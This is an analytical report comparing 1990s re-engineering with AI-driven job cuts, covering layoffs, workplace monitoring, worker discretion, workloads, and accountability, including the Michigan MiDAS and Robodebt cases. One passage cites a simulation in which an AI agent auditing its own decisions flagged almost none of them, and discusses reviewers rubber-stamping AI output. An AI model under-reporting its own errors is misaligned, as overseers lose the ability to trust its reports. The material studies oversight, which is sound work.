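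AI's effect on national employment is still small. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October found no clear link between AI use and employment. Hoque and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI reduced American payroll growth by around 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, through slower hiring as well as layoffs. That would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Goldman Sachs does not think the effect will necessarily stay this small. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink, and Goldman Sachs' research suggests that wider cuts tend not to come until a recession.

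In a recession, it will be harder to tell whether AI caused job cuts or served as a pretext, because an employer has to cut costs and may also have a system that can do some of the work. Payroll records would show when the jobs disappeared, but not whether a manager stopped hiring because the software had taken over the work, because she expected it to, or because sales had fallen.

### Returns and regret

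What happened after the cuts also helps test the explanation. If AI really did the work of the people who left, an employer should have saved their wages without losing output. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of companies that, according to Hoque and colleagues, were introducing "autonomous business capabilities", Gartner's term for this kind of automation. In the survey, 80% of companies had reduced their workforces, but the reductions did not correlate with the return on the companies' investments.

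This undermines the idea that companies get a return on AI by cutting staff, but it does not show that AI failed to do the work. Companies with good returns may have earned them by serving more customers, and some with poor returns may have replaced people successfully but paid too much for the system. Most companies in the survey had also made cuts, so there were few others to compare them with. The Los Angeles Times reported a similar result for the decade before re-engineering. In a study of 140,000 American factories in the 1980s, 55% of productivity gains came at plants that were shrinking and 45% at plants that were adding workers.

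Layoffs may reduce the return on AI investment. In August, researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their jobs, along with companies' financial results, AI investments and layoff announcements. They concluded that cuts made in the name of AI worsen employees' feelings about the technology and so offset the expected productivity gain. The study was observational, so part of the pattern could come from companies that were already in trouble. But the explanation is plausible, and it resembles what critics said in the 1990s about frightened staff withholding their help.

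In an April 2025 survey of 1,000 business leaders, 55% of businesses that had laid people off because of AI admitted making wrong decisions about staffing. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire, and Forrester expects employers to reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. Both are research firms that sell advice, and their forecasts are not counts of people who got their jobs back.

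Rehiring would be good evidence that the work still needed people. It would not prove that the employer had lied, because an executive who sincerely overestimated AI would also have to rehire. Nor would it prove that the employer regretted the cut. Forrester expects some of the replacement jobs to be offshore or lower paid, and a company that replaces experienced staff with cheaper ones may consider the result a success. A researcher would need to compare the new jobs' pay, location and duties with those of the old jobs before calling the rehiring a correction.

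Executives expressed similar regrets in the 1990s. Hammer estimated in 1994 that 70% of the corporate cost cutting he had seen had not achieved the hoped-for results. In both periods, employers cut jobs first and found out afterwards how much work was left. This fits the prediction that cuts will come before redesign, though it is hard to tell how many employers misjudged the technology and how many never based their cuts on it.

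### The record that would settle the matter

To separate the effect of AI from an employer's other reasons for cutting jobs, someone has to measure how many people the work requires before and after deployment, and compare the change with the change in similar units that don't have the system yet. Employers often install software one office at a time, so they could arrange this comparison fairly cheaply. Pacific Bell's regions, for example, started using the Centrex redesign at different times.

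Suppose an insurer has 20 similar claims offices, each of which needs 50 clerks. It gives an AI system to ten of them, chosen at random. Six months later, the offices with AI need 35 clerks to handle the same number and mix of claims to the same standard. The other offices need 45, because the insurer has also simplified its forms. The need for clerks fell by 15 with AI and by 5 without it, so the effect of AI is 10 clerks per office. If the insurer now dismisses 25 clerks from each of the ten offices and names AI as the reason, AI accounts for ten of those cuts and the simpler forms for five, while the other ten clerks are still needed.

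The insurer has to measure the work itself, because the number of employees can fall while the remaining clerks work unpaid overtime or claims pile up. It should count all the hours each claim takes, including contractors' hours and time spent checking the AI system. It should also follow each claim through any appeals and corrections, since a system that wrongly refuses claims will look very efficient at first. Offices without AI must not take on work that the offices using it cannot finish, or the comparison will exaggerate the benefit. The insurer would also have to repeat the measurement whenever it installed a new version of the system.

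The employer should also write down in advance which tasks it expects AI to take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports similar advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which say that a plan must specify the work AI changes. For example, a plan for AI to draft the letters in routine claims can be checked by counting how many letters clerks still write, while a plan to save 20% with AI is too vague to test.

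Measuring the work cannot show why the insurer dismissed the last ten clerks in each office. It may have expected the next version of the system to replace them, or it may have wanted to reduce its costs and given AI as a convenient reason. The best evidence would be the dated documents in which managers set the number of job cuts, compared with the test results they had at the time. The insurer holds both, and its clerks will see only the announcement unless a law or contract requires the insurer to disclose these records.

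## What happened to control over the workers who stayed

Critics of re-engineering expected jobs to get worse for the workers who survived the cuts. They tended to treat closer monitoring, less authority over decisions and heavier workloads as a single complaint, but an employer can impose any one of these without the others. A claims clerk whose computer logs every keystroke may still be free to settle claims as she thinks best. Another clerk may work unmonitored and at an easy pace but have no authority to depart from what the software recommends. A third may have full authority and no monitoring, but twice as many claims as last year.

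Heavier workloads do not show that control tightened. Researchers who studied re-engineered workplaces in the 1990s found that workers had plenty of extra work and stress but lost less freedom than many critics had feared.

### Inside the re-engineered workplaces

Knights and McCabe's *What Happens when the Phone goes Wild?* (1998) is a case study of staff in a re-engineered telephone banking operation. The staff worked in teams, handled several kinds of task and supposedly had more freedom to make decisions. Some welcomed the variety, but managers cared so much about productivity and financial results that staff often got little satisfaction from it. Knights and McCabe concluded that work could become more stressful and intensive for those who kept their jobs.

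They argued that re-engineering was less coercive than its harsher critics feared, partly because it was harder to carry out, and less rational, than its promoters claimed. Managers wanted staff to use their autonomy productively, but staff sometimes used it in ways that disrupted the company's goals. This bank's employees had heavier work but kept some autonomy.

McCabe and Knights (2000) wrote in *The human face of re-engineering in financial services* that companies had designed re-engineering programmes simply to cut costs, including staff costs. Operational managers then had to deal with the resulting low morale, poor job satisfaction and high stress.

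Randle and colleagues were harsher, calling re-engineering destructive and insidious after case studies of how two organisations, DefCo and ServiCo, carried it out. In an earlier working paper on DefCo and a public-sector organisation called MailCo, Randle, Blair and Taylor (1997) contrasted re-engineering with other management fads, which people usually consider superficial and fairly harmless. Re-engineering resembled those fads in content and presentation, but it caused enormous upheaval.

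Pruijt quotes a conference version of the same research, which describes the real purpose of re-engineering as "the development (and imposition) of organizational control systems to secure compliance". Managers at the telephone bank may have had this aim, but they did not fully achieve it.

The most useful measurements come from a large teaching hospital in Ontario that reorganised rapidly under government budget limits. For *The Impact of Re-Engineering and Other Cost Reduction Strategies on the Staff*, Woodward, Shannon and colleagues (1999) surveyed a random sample of 900 employees three times over two years of the reorganisation. Depression, anxiety, emotional exhaustion and job insecurity rose, especially in the first year. By the end of the second year, employees also reported worse teamwork and less clarity about their roles.

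The survey measured workload and discretion separately, which few other studies of the period did. Job demands on the hospital's staff increased throughout the two years, while their influence over their work and their freedom to make decisions hardly changed.

*Predictors of Job Stress and Satisfaction among Hospital Workers during Re-Engineering*, a companion analysis by Woodward, Shannon and Lendrum, reports that 83% of workers still had jobs at the hospital after two years. Among those who stayed, stress had risen and job satisfaction had fallen, whether or not they supervised other people. Because the research followed a single hospital, it cannot show how much of the harm came from re-engineering and how much from the budget limits that prompted it.

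UPS, which supervised its drivers more closely, is the clearest case of increased monitoring. Pruijt, drawing on a 1995 paper by Arunachalam and Subrahmanian, reports that the push to deliver parcels by 10:30 a.m. damaged the company's relations with its drivers. UPS later relented and delegated "the ownership of work" to them. Pruijt notes that working conditions were not an issue when UPS workers went on strike in 1997, which is weak evidence that the improvement lasted.

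### What executives reported in 1994

The July 1994 survey for Pitney Bowes, described by PM Network, had more positive results. Among the companies that had re-engineered, 70% reported that employees had become more productive and 60% believed that employees felt empowered.

At least 28% of the re-engineered companies must have reported both empowerment and harm to the workforce, since 60% reported empowerment and 68% reported harm. Of the companies reporting harm, 75% said that employees were more afraid of losing their jobs and 55% said that employees felt overburdened by added responsibilities. The executives and the workplace researchers therefore disagreed less than their conclusions suggest.

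Combining several jobs into one, which 80% of companies in the survey had done, explains much of this. A clerk who takes over an order from start to finish makes decisions that other people used to make, and also does some of their work. The job can therefore be both empowering, as the executive who designed it might say, and more intense, as a researcher who interviews the clerk might report.

Executives and researchers also had different evidence. Company records show output per employee but rarely how tired employees are. Executives' answers about empowerment, like those about downsizing, were second-hand. Timing also mattered. The hospital's staff reported no decline in patient care during the first year but a significant one later, so an executive interviewed a few months into a project could have given an honest answer that was no longer true a year afterwards.

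Neither side was neutral, since the executives were judging projects they were in charge of and many of the researchers already distrusted re-engineering. The survey's write-up reports that 77% of respondents did not think senior management had lost credibility with employees, and concludes that management had dealt effectively with the morale problems. That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because only the employees could have confirmed it.

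### Monitoring

Managers can now monitor work through software, usually without assigning a person to watch it. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) measured how common the practice is by surveying more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses of software, such as allocating schedules, tracking workers' location, analysing the tone of their calls and penalising poor performance.

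| Share of firms using software to: | Instruct workers | Monitor workers | Evaluate workers | Do any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% | 79% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% | 40% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools. The OECD attributes the high overall rates to its broad definition, which includes software that doesn't use AI and systems that only collect data about workers, so a digital time clock would presumably count.

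Workers report less monitoring than these figures suggest. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright, 2025) uses a survey conducted in all 27 European Union countries in 2024 and 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), more than 70,000 workers took part, and 37% said that employers used AI and other tools to monitor working hours. In the same survey, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 12% reported monitoring of calls or emails and 24% reported automatic allocation of working time. The worker and manager surveys are compatible because a manager can report a tool that the firm uses on only some of its staff, while workers report only the monitoring that they know about and that applies to them.

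Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used such tools reported at least one problem, and 27% thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. A similar share could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions. Concern was most common in the United States, where firms used the most tools. These concerns are more persuasive than complaints from outsiders, because the managers work with the tools and most also thought the tools improved their decisions.

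AI changes what an employer can do with the records. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says employers can now assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. A supervisor at UPS could watch only a few drivers at a time, whereas software can check every call, and each additional call costs very little once the employer has bought the software. Employers using software therefore have less reason to stop supervising so closely than UPS did, because supervisors are expensive.

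Employers now also have a reason to monitor workers that does not appear in the 1990s case studies, which is to train AI. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, because AI agents that use computers need examples of how people use them. It said it would not use the data for anything else. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that after protests the company let staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. If such training works, recordings that could be used to tighten control over workers also help the employer operate with fewer of them.

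There is good evidence that employers monitor workers with software, but little of it comes from the history of re-engineering. The best example from that history is one company that changed its mind. There is also little evidence that monitoring increases specifically after AI-related job cuts. The OECD's figures describe all firms at a single point in time, and a firm that tracks its staff closely may have done so for years before it adopted AI.

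To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the data an employer collects on the same jobs before and after it deploys AI, and find out whether managers use those data to set pay or discipline workers. They would need to do this at both employers that cut staff and similar employers that did not. Software contracts and disciplinary records would be better evidence than managers' recollections.

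### Discretion

Monitoring can reduce workers' discretion even when their formal authority stays the same. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist interviewed by Bussewitz, saw patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. She reviewed their histories and blood tests, adjusted their medicines, and often worked through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers then told her to spend less time with patients. She had less say over how carefully she considered each prescription, although she could still adjust it.

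Software that directs the work itself seems to have larger effects. In *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the European survey by type of tool. Tools that regulate the method and pace of work were most strongly associated with reduced discretion and more intense work. Workers exposed to several tools tended to fare worse than those exposed to one, and the results differed considerably between countries.

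FEPS's *Algoritmen som chef* ("The Algorithm as Boss"), a study of Swedish warehouse workers, similarly found that those who experienced more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and heavier workloads. Workers who had some influence avoided part of the harm.

These are associations, and employers may install such software mainly in jobs that already allowed little freedom. A warehouse picker with a strict quota has little autonomy whether the quota comes from a program or a foreman. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* describes the quantitative evidence from representative surveys as comparatively limited and notes that most research on lost autonomy is qualitative. It also finds that autonomy and support from the organisation can protect workers from some of the effects.

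AI that gives advice has a better record. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software by online chat. An AI system suggested replies and relevant documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the system's developers had trained further on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

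The company introduced the system gradually, mainly between the autumn of 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. The researchers could therefore compare how each agent's performance changed once they had the system with the performance of agents still without it. On average, the system raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the system did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

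The best agents gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, yet they followed the system's suggestions more and more closely. Pay may be one reason, since managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. If agents are free to ignore advice but earn less when they think a problem through, they have less discretion in practice than the rules allow. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the agents may instead have found the suggestions convenient or come to trust them.

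Other results are evidence against the claim that AI dehumanises work. Customers became more polite and asked less often to speak to a manager, and fewer new agents left the company. Agents also seem to have learned from the system, since even during outages, when it gave no suggestions, they were more productive than before they had it.

A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, produced similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer-service agents with an AI assistant worked faster and received higher ratings, and that the agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. In both companies, AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers, and agents stayed in charge of the conversation and could change or disregard the AI's suggestions.

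A smaller gap helps novices, but it also makes experienced agents easier to replace, as Pruijt's argument about exchangeable workers would predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, and they say a firm might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by developing AI to replace them. They studied a company that added AI to existing jobs, so their results do not show what happens to the agents who stay after a company has used AI to eliminate half the department.

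The record of the 1990s only modestly supports the prediction that workers will lose discretion. The hospital's staff had about as much freedom as before, and the bank's had enough to frustrate their managers. With AI, workers' discretion seems to depend on whether the system advises or directs them, and an employer can switch between the two with a software setting. Employers may want to switch from advice to direction as systems improve, because a worker who overrules a more reliable system will be wrong more often.

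An insurer could test this by giving its claims teams the same system and randomly choosing which teams may reject its recommendations freely and which need a supervisor's approval. Researchers would record how often clerks disagreed with the system, how often they were right, and what happened to the pay and ratings of those who disagreed most. Counting only rejections would be misleading, since clerks may accept nearly everything either because the system is good or because they are afraid to object.

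### Workloads after the cuts

The insurer in the earlier example had 50 clerks in each office, needed only 35 after introducing AI and simpler forms, and dismissed 25. The remaining 25 then had to do the work of 35, or 40% more each. Their workload would rise this much whatever reason the insurer gave for the cuts. Of the critics' arguments, the one about the workload of the workers who stayed should therefore apply most readily to AI, provided that employers again cut more jobs than the technology can replace.

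A large survey suggests that many people are in this position. Korn Ferry, a consultancy, questioned more than 16,000 professionals in 11 markets for a report published in September 2026. *The rise of the 'two-job job'* (Lin, 2026) reports that 62% said their workloads had increased significantly over two years and 61% said they were doing more than one role. Over the past year, 42% of organisations had cut management jobs, and 55% of the remaining managers said they were exhausted.

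Korn Ferry did not separate employers that had cut jobs because of AI from the rest, so its figures cannot show that AI was responsible. Lin's example of a company removing managers is Uber, whose chief executive did not attribute the cuts to AI. Korn Ferry recommends redesigning jobs as the remedy, and it also advises companies on how to do that.

The survey suggests that executives and staff still see the same changes differently. Lin reports that 79% of chief executives said AI had improved efficiency, compared with 51% of employees who did not manage anyone. Human Resources Director's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (2026) reports that 63% of employees agreed that using AI made them more efficient, while 52% said it had increased the number of tasks expected of them. (Lin attributes a similar 52% only to workers whom Korn Ferry calls "AI-weary", so the figure may not apply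 to all employees.) As in 1994, workers can become more efficient and still have a heavier load. If AI saves a clerk an hour and her manager gives her 90 minutes of extra work, she gets more done, but her day is half an hour longer.

AI can also increase workloads where nobody has lost a job. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months, observing people at work and conducting more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts that people used AI to take on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once. Often nobody had asked them to. They enjoyed the momentum at first, but on reflection some felt busier and less able to switch off.

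This differs from the telephone bank, where managers pressed for output. But Ye expects voluntary effort to become the standard over time, and an employer could then use that standard to decide how many people it needs. Staff cuts made on that basis would rely on unpaid evening work that people may not keep up.

Checking and adapting AI systems also takes time. Lin describes a two-year field study of a law firm and an academic medical centre by Arvind Karunakaran, Kate Kellogg and Batia Wiesenfeld. Employees who helped build AI tools for the whole organisation had to experiment, review results with colleagues and revise the tools whenever the underlying models changed, and their leaders noticed little of this work. The law firm gave these experts limited continuing support. More than 80% of them eventually dropped out, and three tools remained in use. The medical centre included the work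 in job descriptions, performance reviews and promotions, and has 141 tools. This suggests that the extra load depends partly on whether the employer treats it as part of the job, though the comparison is loose because it covers only two organisations in different professions.

Direct evidence about people who stayed after AI-related cuts is scarce. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, one participant reported "having to take over data science work bc of layoffs due to AI". This single account shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Many participants found that assessing and completing AI-assisted work added to their workload, while others said AI had made their jobs easier.

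In the employee reviews discussed earlier, opinions of AI worsened after AI layoffs, and Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that comments about job security were the most critical. This resembles the fear that executives reported in 1994 and the insecurity at the Ontario hospital. But the reviews are evidence of how the remaining staff felt, and they could have felt insecure without having more work.

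The number of cases per person can also fail to reflect a change in how demanding the cases are. Suppose that out of every 100 claims, 80 are routine and take ten minutes each, while 20 are difficult and take 40 minutes each. Clerks spend half their time on each kind. If AI takes over all the routine claims and the insurer halves its staff, the remaining clerks work the same hours as before but spend them all on difficult claims, dealing with angry customers, missing documents and disputed bills. Their average claim now takes 40 minutes instead of 16, so a manager who keeps the old target will conclude that they are all slow.

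Re-engineering had a milder version of this. Pruijt notes that Hammer and Champy recommended "triage", which meant separating out difficult cases and giving them to specialists. Those specialists were presumably trained for the work, whereas AI may leave difficult cases to whoever remains. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) identifies the same risk of harder, more draining work and burnout in outsourced call centres, along with AI scoring of the calls that people still handle. It presents these as things to measure, because there is little evidence yet on job quality.

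A convincing study would compare four groups of similar offices: those that adopted AI and cut staff, those that adopted AI without cuts, those that cut staff without AI, and those that did neither. Researchers would survey the same employees before the change and several times afterwards, as Woodward and colleagues did, and record their hours, the difficulty of their cases and the time they spent checking the system. If strain rose equally in both groups that cut staff, the cuts would be to blame and AI would have added little. If it also rose where AI arrived without cuts, the technology or the way managers used it would be part of the cause. The researchers would have to trace people who resigned, since those under most strain may leave first. They would also have to continue for at least two years, because a one-year study at the Ontario hospital would have missed the decline in how staff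 rated patient care.

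## Who answers for mistakes when staff are replaced by a system

When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the clerk who refused it answers to her manager, who can question, retrain or dismiss her. The insurer also has to answer to the claimant. An employer can strengthen one kind of accountability while weakening the other. If it logs everything its clerks do, it can hold them closely to account and still leave the claimant with nobody to call who can reopen the case.

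The 1990s argument over accountability was mainly about workers and managers. Since then, people outside the organisation have raised the largest disputes over automated decisions, because they wanted the organisation to be accountable to them.

### The process owner and the critics

In most companies in 1990, accountants, auditors and supervisors checked other people's work. Hammer traced this to an assumption that ordinary workers had neither the time nor the knowledge to make decisions. He wanted the people who did the work to decide, with controls built into the process and fewer layers of managers above them. One manufacturer let its departments order cheap supplies directly from approved sellers and pay by credit card. The purchasing department no longer handled these orders, but the company checked a record of all the card transactions against its accounts every month. At an electronics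 company, one customer service representative took charge of five steps that separate departments had handled, so the customer had a single contact who always knew the status of the order.

These examples support the advocates' claim that a redesign could make responsibility clearer, for customers as well as managers. Hammer's slides for MIT's business school, *Process Redesign Methodology*, also described a "process owner", a senior person with accountability and authority for a whole process. The owner's duties included those of "heat taker" and "compliance officer". Hammer saw that it would be difficult to find an owner with both the clout and the focus the role needed. An executive powerful enough to change a process that crosses several departments will usually have many other responsibilities.

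At Mutual Benefit Life, a case manager answered for each application, whereas a process owner would answer for how the company handled all of them. If software replaces the case managers, a customer can still find out who is in charge of the process, but nobody knows her file.

Wray-Bliss and Willmott (1996), in *Process reengineering, information technology and the transformation of accountability*, disputed the promise that re-engineering would give workers an "empowered" form of accountability. Orlikowski, Walsham and Jones (1996) summarise the chapter's argument in their edited volume, *Information Technology and Changes in Organizational Work*. Wray-Bliss and Willmott found little resemblance between re-engineering and "socializing" accountability, a term in accounting research for the way colleagues of similar standing explain themselves to one another, usually face to face. Re-engineering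 remained essentially hierarchical, so workers still answered to their superiors. Wray-Bliss and Willmott expected this contradiction to cause trouble when companies put re-engineering into practice, and to give employees chances to resist it.

The critics were disputing the claims of re-engineering's promoters, not investigating who took the blame for errors at a particular company. Their argument is also compatible with Hammer's point about customers, because a case manager could be the only contact a customer needed and still answer only to her superiors.

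An automated office may lose the informal checking among colleagues that the idea of socializing accountability points to. Clerks who sit together ask each other about odd cases and notice when a colleague or a form keeps causing errors. No manager designed this check, so it is unlikely to appear on a chart of the process, and an employer that dismisses most of the clerks also removes most of the checking.

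In *Information Systems and Public Sector Accountability*, Heeks concluded that information technology had supported accountability in some public bodies and undermined it in others, depending mainly on what managers decided.

### How much ten people can check

A staff cut limits how much checking an employer can promise. In an invented example, an office of 100 people decides 4,000 cases a day, or 40 each. The employer installs an AI system that drafts every decision, and keeps ten people to check the drafts. A proper check takes as long as deciding the case used to, so the ten can check 400 drafts a day, or 10%. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, there are 80 errors a day. Random checks will cover about eight of these, and the other 72 will go out.

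| Arrangement | Staff | Drafts checked | Errors reached | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 10 | 400 | 8 | 72 |
| Checks on the riskiest 400 drafts, if they contain half the errors | 10 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Random checks with more staff | 50 | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |
| A check on every draft | 100 | 4,000 | 80 | 0 |

Choosing the right drafts to check is worth as much here as hiring 40 more people. Hammer similarly asked in 1990 what would happen if a manager reviewed only purchase requests above $500. But anyone can see the size of an order, whereas a wrong draft from an AI system may look just like a correct one. If the method of choosing is no better than chance, the result is the same as in the first row. Unless checking is quicker than deciding, checking every draft properly takes all 100 people and saves the employer no labour.

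*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) explored the same trade-off in a simulation where AI agents allocated scarce resources and a separate AI auditor could review only some of their decisions. As the load grew, the auditor covered far fewer decisions but judged the ones it reached about as well as before. Reviewing risky cases first reduced the share of biased decisions that escaped notice from 43.8% to 20.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Human reviewers get tired, so in a real office the quality of the checks might fall along with the coverage.

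The employer might use a second AI system to check all 4,000 drafts. The simulation suggests that this system should at least be separate from the one that wrote them. An agent auditing its own work flagged well under 1% of its decisions, while a separate auditor flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule it applied. An auditor that almost never objects is of little use, though the higher rates don't prove that the separate auditor's flags were right.

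Random checks are still worth keeping because they show how often the system is wrong. The chance that 400 random checks would miss all 80 errors is about one in 5,000. If the errors have a common cause, such as a date the system misreads on one form, finding eight may be enough to correct all 80. A hundred clerks are likely to make more varied mistakes, which are harder to trace to one cause.

Instead of having the ten remaining clerks check a sample, a manager may tell them to approve every draft. Each clerk then has 400 drafts to get through in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, compared with 12 minutes for a proper check. A person still approves every decision, but that approval is much weaker evidence that the decision was properly checked.

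*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when reviewers come to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. This can go on for a long time before an obvious failure reveals it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes older evidence of the same tendency. Flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases where their judgement matters most.

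The automated office may still serve people better than the old one did, depending on how many errors the clerks made. Even with random checks, the new arrangement makes 72 errors a day. That is fewer than the 120 the original 100 clerks made if they got 3% of cases wrong, but more than the 40 they made if they got 1% wrong. An employer that never measured its clerks' errors can't know whether the public is better or worse off.

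### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A state report quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) described the $47 million system as designed to operate "without human intervention". Steve Gray, a law professor who managed a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. Gray spoke for people in dispute with the agency, but his account fits the state's description. The system's effects on claimants are better documented than the number of jobs it eliminated.

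MiDAS ran on logic trees, a series of fixed rules programmed by the agency, and was not AI in today's sense. According to the 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw, it issued fraud findings against claimants who failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. It also lacked some of the information it needed. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, published by Government Technology, describes agency records that point to a major fault in how the software imported data.

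The error rate depends on which cases one counts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud cases flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015, and says the state found 93% of the findings it reviewed to be wrong. The 93% covers findings that the computer made itself, not all 53,633 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The rate was lower in a later review of about 28,000 cases from the same period. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that staff had reversed about 47.5% of the cases reviewed that year and confirmed the rest.

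The later group probably included many cases in which employees played some part. If so, human involvement was associated with fewer errors, but many still occurred. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, so it had little reason to exaggerate how many were wrong.

At an error rate of 93%, anyone who checked ten of the computer's findings at random could have expected about nine to be wrong. The agency could therefore have discovered the problem without a large staff, but it needed someone who was assigned to check the findings and had the authority to stop the system.

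Grant Bauserman's case shows what it was like to seek a correction. He had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested online within the time limit, and that the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It finally examined the information he had submitted, and in September it declared its findings "null and void". He got his money back almost ten months after the accusation.

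The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, issued in a separate lawsuit, shows who could have intervened. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, was a process owner much as Hammer described, with the final say over forms, procedures and changes to MiDAS. Her name appeared on the fraud questionnaires and findings, under the words "authorized by". She testified that she had not known of any "issues" with the system, despite critical press coverage. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The court could not tell whether he had given it to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

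The employees who dealt with claimants had much less power. Debra Singleton led the unit that collected the alleged debts, but she could not stop a collection. If callers wanted to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. Another unit assembled files to help the state oppose claimants' attempts to clear their debts through bankruptcy, and it had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid.

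MiDAS therefore kept the handoffs that Hammer wanted to abolish, and claimants had no equivalent of a case manager. A defender of re-engineering could fairly argue that Michigan automated decisions without redesigning the process around the claimant.

In about August 2015, employees warned Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had its automatic fraud decisions switched off. The following month, a US Labor Department official told her by email that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no clear rule against this. The department formally found a violation in November. Metro Times later reported that employees now reviewed and issued every fraud finding.

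### From blame to compensation

Courts found it easier to hold Michigan responsible than its officials. In 2019 a federal appeals court rebuked employees who blamed the program for the errors, pointing out that they had been "implementing, overseeing and continuing" it, according to Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019). The district court later dismissed the claims against three unit heads, including Singleton, because they had not authorised the policies, but it allowed the claims against Moffet-Massey and Geskey to continue. In 2023 a divided appeals court ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, though it sharply criticised the state's use of the system, according to Ferguson's *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (2023).

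Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, played important parts in developing MiDAS. They argued that they had not caused the claimants' injuries and sought a ruling in their favor without a trial. The district judge found enough evidence to refuse, which left open whether they were liable.

Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency itself in a state court in 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people can recover money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy exists, whether or not the employees involved were following official policy. Someone harmed by an automated decision can therefore win compensation without finding the official who wrote the faulty rule. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would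 have kept the test that lower courts had been using and denied damages under it.

The case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 per person and came more than eight years after the suit began. Government Technology reports that 20,000 or more people were falsely accused, so the settlement did not cover most of them. One of the three original plaintiffs had lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline for suing.

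Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made similar errors on a larger scale. The government took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. People with irregular earnings could appear to owe money when they did not. Staff had previously investigated these mismatches, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands.

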